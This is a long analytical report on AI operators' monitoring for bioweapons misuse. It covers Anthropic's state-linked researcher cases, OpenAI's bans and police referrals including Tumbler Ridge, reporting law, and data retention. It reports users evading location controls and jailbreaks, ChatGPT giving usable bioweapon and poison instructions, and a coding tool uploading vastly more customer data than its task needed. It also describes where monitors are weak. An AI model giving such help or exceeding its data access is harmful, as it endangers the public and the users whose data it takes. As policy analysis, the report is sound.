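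Anthropic counted the researchers' citations of articles on the dual-use risks of protein design as a sign of awareness. This is weak evidence, because a conscientious scientist would cite the same articles. The company learned from information the user had shared with Claude that the work belonged to a state-supported programme, so the reviewer would have had less evidence if the user had been more discreet.

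The other researcher used Claude in several projects to redesign toxins by computer, again with mostly medical aims and under a national research programme. The work also covered a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus on the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, which the researcher asked to keep vague. That request looks more worrying given the subject and the state funding, though ordinary secrecy could explain it.

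Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases in May 2026, citing violations of its rules on location.

### The 30-day sweep

The five investigations do not show how common such work is, because Anthropic selected them as notable examples. Starting from institutions instead of alerts, Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

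Anthropic did not say how many it meant by "some". If "most" means more than half, no more than about 17 of the 35 had that potential, and the true number could be much lower. Anthropic also did not say how many of the 35 its classifiers had flagged. That number would have helped show what an alert-based review misses.

Some press accounts did not distinguish the suspect projects from the rest. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all of the roughly 35 efforts as having "potentially concerning activity". Its readers would think every project was suspect, when the main finding was that most were not. The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic introduces the sweep immediately after a sentence about the range of potentially concerning activity on its platform.

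Coverage of the five cases varied just as much. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* says the models were "being used to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic did not claim. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the company had found no concrete instance of a scientist with nefarious aims. Anthropic's position is narrower than either, as it has neither said that the researchers intended harm nor cleared them.

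### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, along with the specific agents and techniques. It said that they are working scientists who could be in danger if identified. This was the right decision, given how little the company claims to know about their motives. But it means nobody outside the company can look up the publications, funding and affiliations on Koblentz's list. He told Gounder that it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme.

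Two former US officials read the report before its release. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes one of them, Andrew Weber, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber's description goes well beyond Anthropic's own conclusion. The other, Susan Monarez, thought the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Reading a finished report is a much weaker check than reading the conversations behind it. An operator could let an independent specialist read those conversations in confidence, without publishing anyone's name.

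Critics also question how much the evasion proves. Koblentz accepted that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but said that scientists may simply want the best tools for their research and careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European counterparts.

Everyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to get around the block, so evading it can't distinguish a weapons scientist from a cancer researcher. Concealment that the location rules don't explain, such as the vague progress reports, is more suspicious.

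The location rules also make the bans hard to interpret. Anthropic could close the account without deciding whether the venom atlas was dangerous, because those rules already barred the user. A researcher in Boston could ask the same questions without breaking the location rules, and the published cases don't show what Anthropic would do in that case.

### Why Anthropic acted anyway

"What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz about the chikungunya application. He still found gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning. The company chose caution because missing a real attempt could have severe consequences.

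As with alert thresholds, this reasoning works best when a false alarm does little harm. A company can easily justify banning an account that already broke its location rules, though the ban may still deprive an innocent scientist of a useful tool.

Anthropic also had reason to be cautious because it can no longer dismiss a worrying project by saying Claude is too weak to make a difference. For highly technical work, it wants to use trusted access rather than rely on classifiers alone.

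Anthropic took the five cases as evidence that institutions linked to states of concern are doing significant dual-use research and routinely get round its controls to use Claude for it. It did not present them as proof of an imminent attack. The company argues that AI providers can see activity that governments and international organisations can't. For instance, the researcher who wrote vague progress reports still revealed a good deal about a national programme to Claude. Anthropic believes that such early knowledge gives governments time to respond through policy or, in the most extreme cases, law enforcement.

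## Suspending users, sharing findings and telling the authorities

An operator's options range from doing nothing to making a referral, which means reporting a user to the authorities. Harsher options need stronger evidence.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Risk of acting too early | Risk of acting too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer answer | One exchange in a restricted category | Researchers get vague answers | The user already has the details |
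| Stricter refusals for the account | Several flags, or one serious one | A scientist loses help with ordinary work | The user collects dual-use help piece by piece |
| Closer watching | A pattern that nobody has explained | Staff read harmless conversations | Older records have expired |
| Suspension | A clear breach of the rules, or strong signs of a harmful purpose | An innocent user loses a tool, or a guilty one learns of the investigation | The user keeps getting help |
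| Warning other companies | Confirmed abuse, with details that others can match | One company's mistake spreads | The user is already using another model |
| Referral | A credible danger to people | Police investigate an innocent person | Police have no time to prevent the harm |

### Limiting an account without closing it

OpenAI can apply a stricter refusal boundary to GPT-6 Astra users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This boundary applies to everything the user asks, whereas a safer answer affects only one exchange.

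The stricter setting needs less evidence than a suspension because the operator can easily reverse it and the user keeps most of the service. It also lets reviewers see what the user asks next without giving much help. But the operator should set a date to review it. Otherwise, a virologist who was wrongly flagged once could get worse answers for years and never learn why.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced a similar series of steps for violent conversations. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give more guarded answers when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. It will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. The company bans accounts it finds have broken its rules on violence. A temporary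 pause could also work well for suspected weapons development, since it would stop the user getting more help while a specialist reviews the case.

Suspension is harder to time. Once the operator suspends a user, it learns nothing more about their plans, and the user knows that someone has noticed. Waiting would produce more evidence, but the operator would have to keep serving a possible attacker. A sensible compromise is to withhold dangerous help immediately and delay the suspension only if a few more days of monitoring could answer a specific question.

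A suspension also has to cover the person, not just one account. The developers of the covert platform that Anthropic banned were back within days. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says the company may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. The company aims to cut off access as soon as it confirms a serious enough breach, and users can appeal.

### What the Wall Street Journal reported

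On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, and that some had received usable answers. The questions surged after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in summer 2025, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). They covered toxins, ways to spread pathogens through the air and changes that would help a virus resist vaccines.

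*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) lists the Journal's sources as current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. They said ChatGPT patiently gave instructions that a high school student could follow. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

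OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. The company told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons, and that it refers such cases to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. It also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates the models before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

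The Journal also reported, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, yet the company lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because this would block health researchers. That is a real drawback, but the problematic answers seem to have gone well beyond what a health researcher would miss if the models refused.

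OpenAI had claimed that if harmful help got past GPT-5's safeguards, it would find the user and respond before severe harm followed. The company did find these users, and no attack by any of them appears in reports on the investigation. But if a user already had complete instructions, closing the account would only have prevented follow-up questions.

The reporting does not establish what the users intended. Pearl notes that the Journal did not fully explain how OpenAI detected the questions, though the Journal strongly implied that they came from real users rather than authorised tests. Real users include curious teenagers, novelists and people who enjoy testing a chatbot's limits. Someone asking about poison may also be thinking of suicide or of killing one person.

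Several other facts would help in judging OpenAI's decision:

- how many of the hundreds received a usable answer, rather than a refusal or a vague one;
- how long they kept access afterwards;
- whether any of them tried to buy materials;
- how thoroughly reviewers examined each account before deciding not to refer it.

It is unclear even when the questions were asked. Pearl places them in summer 2025, while The Decoder says they have arrived since then, which could mean a full year. The specialists' verdict also has limits, because a correct description of a method doesn't show that a novice could carry it out.

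### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known test of a referral rule involved gun violence, not biological or chemical weapons. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over violent conversations. The Wall Street Journal later reported that some employees had wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

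On 10 February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting. Hitchins (2026) reports in *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation* that nine people were killed. In July, police still described their investigation as active.

The ban did not end the shooter's access to ChatGPT. After the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that the shooter had opened a second account, which the company discovered only after police released the shooter's name. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers a later media investigation, which alleges that in the months before the attack ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using accessories for 3D-printed weapons and took part in graphic violent fantasies. If some of those chats took place after the June 2025 ban, the shooter was using another account that OpenAI had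 not detected.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police might have visited, found no grounds to act and closed the case. But they could have compared the chats with information OpenAI did not have, such as earlier calls to the home or access to guns. The plan may also have involved someone else. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a 30-year-old Washington resident and charged them with helping to coordinate the attack (Joveski, 2026, *U.S. resident charged with helping coordinate Tumbler Ridge shooting*). An operator that sees only one person's chats may have no way to discover an accomplice.

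OpenAI's decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time, because many people write about violence and never act. But even without hindsight, the test was flawed. It required the danger to be imminent as well as credible, so a credible plan for an attack eight months away could fail it.

This flaw matters even more for biological weapons. OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of help, so the danger could be credible early but imminent only when the work is almost finished, by which time the user may have stopped asking questions. A better test for weapons would consider how credible the threat is, how many people it could harm and whether the user has taken a practical step, such as trying to obtain a restricted material. The operator could then refer a slow but serious project without reporting everyone who asks an alarming question.

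### What changed afterwards

OpenAI has loosened its rule for referring users to the authorities. Gizmodo reported that the earlier rule allowed a referral if a human reviewer found that someone posed an imminent threat to others. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk, but it now describes its criteria as flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT. The company told Canadian officials that, under the revised rules, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

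The post also describes how a case reaches the police. An automated system flags the conversation, and a trained reviewer examines it along with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. If the reviewer sees signs of serious real-world harm, the company investigates further and assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. For a suspected weapons project, the company would also need a biologist or chemist to judge whether the laboratory plan would work.

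In October, OpenAI added restrictions on reconstructions of past mass attacks, including how the attackers obtained their weapons. These apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. The company also promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats it ends automatically.

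In September 2026, British Columbia announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in California over its failure to notify law enforcement of threats made on ChatGPT, according to the Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General's statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). The province's attorney general has also asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports. The lawsuit could affect other companies before any new law does, because a large award would make it more expensive for them not to report threats.

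### What the referral numbers show

Press reports had put OpenAI's earlier total at 15 to 30 police referrals a year. The company made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of over 800 a year, or roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier number. The two figures may not count exactly the same things, but the company has clearly become much more willing to contact the police.

The Journal's "hundreds" of users means at least 200. At the earlier rate, referring them all would have meant sending the police between 7 and 13 years' worth of referrals at once. That doesn't excuse sending none, but it suggests that the company would have needed a way to pick out the most worrying cases.

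An increase in referrals does not necessarily mean that more attacks are being prevented. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plans, but Rijo notes that the company gave no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. OpenAI also did not say whether any of the referrals concerned biological or chemical weapons.

OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one about a Brazilian farmer. The farmer was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, which suggests that OpenAI made this referral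 before the quarter it was describing.

The farmer's lawyer, who denies the farmer's guilt, complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, a message can be ambiguous. A user who writes "yes, do that" might be accepting an offer to plan an attack or an offer to find a therapist. For a suspected weapons project, the police would also need to know whether the model gave any useful help. A referral should therefore include both sides of the relevant conversation, the innocent explanations that reviewers considered and how confident they are. Specialists can receive any hazardous technical detail separately.

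Operators also need to consider which government will receive the report, because a referral to local police may protect people in one country but endanger an innocent scientist in another.

### Warning other companies

A banned user can open an account with a competitor the same day. If one company refuses to help with the dangerous part of a project and another helps with the rest, neither sees the whole project. Anthropic told the other affected AI companies about the covert platform.

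Companies can share three kinds of information, and each requires a different level of evidence. Describing a jailbreak helps other companies fix the same weakness and need not identify anyone. Sharing a network address or payment fingerprint can expose a group of linked accounts, but unrelated accounts may match if many people use the same service. Naming a person could cut them off from every major model, so the company should first confirm the abuse and give the person a way to appeal. A company that receives a warning should treat it as a reason to check its own logs, which may confirm the suspicion or reveal an innocent explanation.

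Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Cooperation has gone further in child protection, where OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (2026) describes coordination across many organisations as well established. Companies can compare digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a match identifies a known image on any platform.

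The meaning of a question about growing a virus depends on its context, so companies would have to share some of that context along with the match. This raises privacy problems and makes mistakes harder to spot. It is safest to start by sharing jailbreaks and infrastructure that a company has already tied to confirmed abuse.

### What the law permits and requires

US law lets an operator tell the authorities about a dangerous user but generally does not require it. The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications providers can disclose, but a provider may give a government body the content of messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Courts have not settled how far the Act applies to chatbots, but an operator that meets the conditions of this exception has a sound basis for a referral.

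The statutory test is looser than OpenAI's. In 2002, Congress removed the word "immediate" from the description of the danger, so a provider does not have to show that an attack is about to happen. It still needs a reason to disclose the information "without delay". An attempt to obtain a dangerous pathogen could be such a reason, even if an attack were months away.

Police can also ask OpenAI for data in an emergency. The company received 10 such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 for the first half of 2026. These figures cover government requests and don't include the referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

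No federal statute requires AI companies to report questions about making weapons, according to CybersecAsia. OpenAI therefore had no such duty to report the users in the Journal's investigation. New state and European laws require AI developers to report incidents, but they mostly cover harm that has already happened.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain thefts of a model and certain cases in which a model escapes control or deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A user's request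 for weapons help doesn't meet this definition, and providing that help probably doesn't either until someone is harmed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Its definition of these incidents closely follows California's, so it is also unlikely to cover a suspicious user.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for harm. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which include a single death that an AI system directly or indirectly causes. But the Act, too, requires a report only when an incident has actually occurred.

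| Event | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for weapons help and the model refuses | No report | No report |
| The model gives usable instructions, but nobody acts on them | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Someone uses the instructions to kill one person | Probably no report | Report |
| Someone uses them to kill 60 people | Report | Report |

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to requiring companies to report users. Hosting services must tell the police promptly when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, but it is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content. If it does, a company could be required to report a credible weapons plan in Europe, while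 reporting the same plan in the United States would be voluntary.

A broader federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, was introduced in June 2026. It would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological and chemical threats. Reports of the most serious would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. If the final wording counted a single user's attempt as a threat, the law would create a much wider reporting duty than California's or New York's.

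### Whether reporting should be compulsory

There is a good case for some duty to report. At present a company can find a dangerous person, close the account and tell nobody, even though the person can continue elsewhere. It may prefer not to tell the authorities because a referral would reveal that its model attracted, or even helped, an attacker. A legal duty would make companies treat similar cases more consistently and give staff who want to contact the police a stronger argument.

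The effect would depend on when the duty applied. In the invented service, 8 attackers and 100 harmless users were left after the second stage of screening. Suppose human reviewers kept 7 of those attackers and 5 of the harmless users, and the police spent 10 hours on each report.

| When the company must report | Reports | Attackers among them | Police time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first automated flag | About 10,000 | 9 | About 100,000 hours |
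| After the second automated flag | 108 | 8 | 1,080 hours |
| After human review | 12 | 7 | 120 hours |

Reporting at the first flag would reveal two more attackers than waiting for human review, but it would take more than 50 extra years of police work. With that many reports, the police would skim them and might miss all nine attackers. A single missed biological attack could be so harmful that reporting after human review, the middle option, is justified, provided that specialists read the reports.

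US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, compared with a little over two police referrals a day in the third quarter. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them and forwards them to law enforcement. OpenAI says several reports may concern the same user or image, so the total overstates the number of people involved.

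That system can work at this scale partly because the image is evidence of a crime. A question about weapons rarely is, so someone has to investigate before the police can act on it. Requiring companies to report every suspicious question would shift that investigation from the company, which has the full log, to officers who have only an extract.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this. It could apply once a human reviewer, with specialist advice, reasonably believed that a user was trying to obtain, make or use a biological or chemical weapon, even if the danger was not imminent. Reports would go to a specialist office instead of a general police tip line. In the United States, the FBI already has field office staff who coordinate responses to weapons of mass destruction.

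The duty would also need to discourage deliberate ignorance. If a company had to report only what its reviewers found, it could reduce its legal exposure by reviewing fewer accounts. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a reasonable level of monitoring, though that would strengthen the privacy objections. They could also protect companies that decide in good faith not to report someone, as long as reviewers recorded their reasons. An independent inspector could then read a random sample of the unreported cases, which might reveal another misjudged threat without every case going to the police.

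## What monitoring costs in privacy

A law requiring AI companies to look for weapons projects would also require them to scan everyone else's conversations, which the main operators already do voluntarily. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, marriages and unpublished research, so looking for a handful of attackers means scanning a great deal of private material unrelated to weapons.

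The harm to privacy depends largely on what happens after the scan. In the hypothetical service, software scans the messages of all 10 million users, but reviewers open only 108 accounts. Deleting a harmless message within seconds is far less intrusive than keeping it for years or handing it to a court.

### Who bears the cost

Machine scanning affects every user. If the software clears a message and keeps no copy, the user loses about as much privacy as when a spam filter scans an email. Most of the harm comes from mistakes and from what the operator does with the scan results.

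Storing chats affects the privacy of everyone whose chats are kept, including people the monitor never flags. Stored data can leak, and a company may collect far more than it needs. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a test in which a coding tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much. The company later deleted customers' data, but it was unclear how customers could verify this. People whose chats are kept in a safety log also have difficulty verifying deletion.

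Human review affects far fewer people than automated scanning, nearly all of them innocent, but it intrudes on them much more. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* advises users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google's reviewers also read some chats to improve answers, so users can't assume that only suspicious conversations reach a person.

When a company stores chats, a court can order it to disclose them, even if the users are not suspected of anything and have no part in the dispute. In 2025, during the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted and that the company would normally have erased within 30 days. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

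Monitoring can lead people to censor their own questions because they think someone may be watching. The best evidence comes from studies of online behavior around June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views fell immediately by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and a rising trend became a falling one. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked 282 Google search terms in eleven countries. People searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell.

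Both studies concern state surveillance, so they are indirect evidence about chatbot monitoring. People may worry less about a company, which can't arrest them. But a chatbot account can hold years of intimate conversation, and OpenAI now makes more than 200 police referrals a quarter, so users have some reason to associate company monitoring with state surveillance.

Self-censorship could affect many more people than human review does. In the invented service, reviewers would read 108 accounts, but if 1% of the 10 million users each dropped one legitimate question, 100,000 questions would go unasked. The 1% is a guess. Some of those questions would matter, such as a parent's question about whether a swallowed chemical is dangerous.

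Knowing that they are monitored can also deter attackers. Feldman and colleagues see this as an advantage of their scheme for biology software, in which users know the host can trace their activity to them. But any announcement meant to deter attackers will also reach toxicology students who are nervous about being monitored.

### How long operators keep conversations

The retention periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for developers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice for its Gemini app.

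| Service | Ordinary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it | Not specified |
| OpenAI's programming interface | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | Up to 30 days, in the same logs |
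| Claude's consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off activity saving | Up to 3 years after human review | No fixed period; Google keeps some abuse-prevention data longer |

For ordinary ChatGPT and Claude conversations, the 30 days in these policies start when the user deletes the chat, so a chat that nobody deletes can last for years. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse logs for at most 30 days in total.

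Deleting a chat doesn't always remove every copy. Google keeps chats for up to three years if its reviewers have read them, even if the user deletes them. It disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years, with identifying details removed, if the user has allowed training on them.

Business customers get different terms, though Anthropic applies the same two-year and seven-year limits to flagged chats in its commercial products. Google keeps prompts and answers sent through the Gemini API for 55 days. xAI, the maker of Grok, promises to delete business customers' content within 30 days of a session, with exceptions, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

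Anthropic's longest retention period applies to the scores its system gives conversations. Suppose the system wrongly flags a student's chat today as a violation. Anthropic could delete the text in December 2028 but keep the score until December 2033. For those five years, the score would remain on file, but nobody could check it against what the student wrote. An old score may also come from a classifier that the company has since replaced because it made too many mistakes.

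An operator could fix much of this by deleting the score when a reviewer clears the chat, which would cost almost nothing in detection.

### Why customers want zero data retention

Zero data retention contracts prevent the operator from keeping prompts and answers, but OpenAI still has to retain images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review and report them.

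Many organisations want these contracts because the information isn't theirs to share. A hospital holds patients' records, and a law firm holds documents that its clients expect to stay confidential. Some businesses have to tell all their customers when a new supplier starts storing data, and then rewrite their contracts. Microsoft lets eligible customers opt out of storage and human review because some conclude they have no right to permit either, but it warns that its detection of abuse may then be less accurate.

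Ordinary users can't usually get the same protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's offer excludes consumer ChatGPT plans. A patient who asks ChatGPT about a diagnosis at home may therefore leave a longer record with OpenAI than a hospital that sends the same question through a business product.

Under zero retention, the operator can scan each exchange but cannot compare it with earlier sessions. In Isak and Dressman's test, linking sessions raised recall by about 30 percentage points. This is a rough guide to how much detection the operator loses, though the test did not involve biology.

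Some attacks also become obvious only across many prompts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier prompts can't detect this pattern.

Customers can also be victims of misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes criminals who stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A hospital whose key was stolen would probably want someone to notice that its account had begun sending queries about something far outside medicine.

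### The 30-day rule for the most capable models

Anthropic introduced a retention requirement on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applies to "covered models", which the company considers a substantial step up in capability and misuse risk. These now include Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

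Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* told businesses that the rule overrode existing zero retention agreements for traffic to the new models, with no way to opt out. Customers could keep their old terms only by using older models. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an Anthropic risk report in which the company predicted the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

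OpenAI responded in August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that some serious misuse is visible only across several interactions, but said it could detect it without holding readable customer data. Its system, Private Safety Processing, analyzes content that is either kept in storage the customer controls or encrypted on OpenAI's computers with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns and sends OpenAI the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI's staff see the text only if the customer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal.

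On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. The company says it consulted more than 100 customers, including all the US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

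Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day data retention as the default in November, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported a change of course. Eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention on Fable models for their internal applications while Anthropic introduces the new system.

Customers who use these models through another company's cloud face similar rules. Google logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days when its cloud customers use Claude Fable or GPT Astra, although approved projects can get an exemption.

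The new designs work well against stolen keys and dishonest employees, because the customer wants to catch both, but they are weaker when the customer is the one misusing the model. If a front company were working on a weapon, Anthropic's system would send the alert to the people doing the work. OpenAI would at least learn that something serious had happened and could suspend the account, but it couldn't read the conversation to find out whether the project was a weapon or a vaccine.

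OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm, and then store and read the conversations its classifiers flag. But it promises to notify the customer in writing first, which would give a guilty customer time to stop.

### What European law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, includes a purpose limitation rule that requires a company to say why it is collecting personal data and bars it from reusing the data for an incompatible purpose. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists preventing misuse, including by monitoring content, among its purposes. That purpose covers scanning chats for weapons work but not selling the same logs to advertisers.

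Training on flagged conversations is a harder case. Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection, even if the user has not agreed to training. A regulator might well accept this, because improving detection is close to the original purpose of safety review. But users whose harmless chats were flagged by mistake also lose the choice of whether those chats are used for training.

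Monitoring must also be proportionate. Google cites "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for processing Gemini chats to detect abuse. A company using this basis has to show that its interest is genuine, that the processing is necessary and that users' rights don't outweigh the interest. Preventing a biological attack is a serious interest, but an operator will find it harder to show that it needs to keep a month of unrelated conversations to do so.

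Stricter rules protect special-category data, which includes information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. A company can't process such data on the basis of a legitimate interest alone. It also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. Chatbot logs contain a lot of this information, and a company can't filter out messages about someone's depression, for example, without first processing them.

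The EU's highest court made this problem worse for operators in a 2023 case about Meta. It ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rules for sensitive data apply to the whole set. Operators have a good argument for monitoring, but their legal basis for scanning every conversation is less secure. European lawmakers could settle this by authorising narrow scanning for weapons, with limits on storage and reuse.

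European law also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, and it lets people ask for a human to intervene. Losing a chatbot account may not always count as serious, but losing access to a tool needed for work might. These limits make fully automated review less attractive, even though it keeps strangers from reading private conversations. Automated review also removes the person who could notice that the software was wrong.

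### What US law allows

In the United States, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches limits the government, not private companies. An AI company can search its own service for its own reasons without a warrant, subject to other privacy laws and its promises to users. If the police ask it to search someone's chats on their behalf, the company may become an agent of the government, in which case the constitutional limits apply.

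The police can generally look at what a company has already found without getting a warrant, but courts disagree about how much further they can go. In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known images of child sexual abuse, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court held that an officer who opened them needed a warrant, because he learned more than Google had. Two other appeals courts had reached the opposite result in similar cases.

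If courts applied Wilson to chatbots, the police might need a warrant to read a conversation referred to them only because of a classifier's score. They would have a stronger case for reading it without one if a reviewer had already read it. The new systems that prevent the operator's staff from reading customers' text could therefore slow down the police, except in an emergency. Civil libertarians would probably consider that an advantage.

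Compulsory monitoring would raise a larger problem. Federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find but expressly does not require them to search for it, which has helped courts treat their searches as private. If a new law ordered AI companies to search every chat for weapons projects, a defendant could argue that the company had searched on the government's behalf without a warrant, and the evidence might be inadmissible. A law that only required companies to report what they find would be less vulnerable to this argument.

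### Ways to reduce the cost

| Measure | What it protects | What it gives up in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Group summaries with a minimum size | Individuals and small groups | Lone attackers |
| Short retention unless flagged | Most conversations | Slow projects that begin with harmless questions |
| Scores without text | The content of conversations | The context needed to interpret a score |
| Restricted reviewer access | Flagged users, from casual browsing by staff | Some speed, and some freedom to follow leads |
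| Audit logs | Users, from staff who abuse their access | Almost nothing |
| Storage under the customer's control | Business data, from the operator's staff | Dishonest customers |

In Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping similar conversations, the model leaves private details out of its summaries, the software hides groups below a minimum size, and an automated check looks for anything that could identify someone. Anthropic's employees don't see the raw conversations in research on general usage. These protections suit research on how thousands of people use Claude. But if the minimum were 50 accounts, all 10 attackers in the invented service could ask the same question and still be hidden. Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum for safety work.

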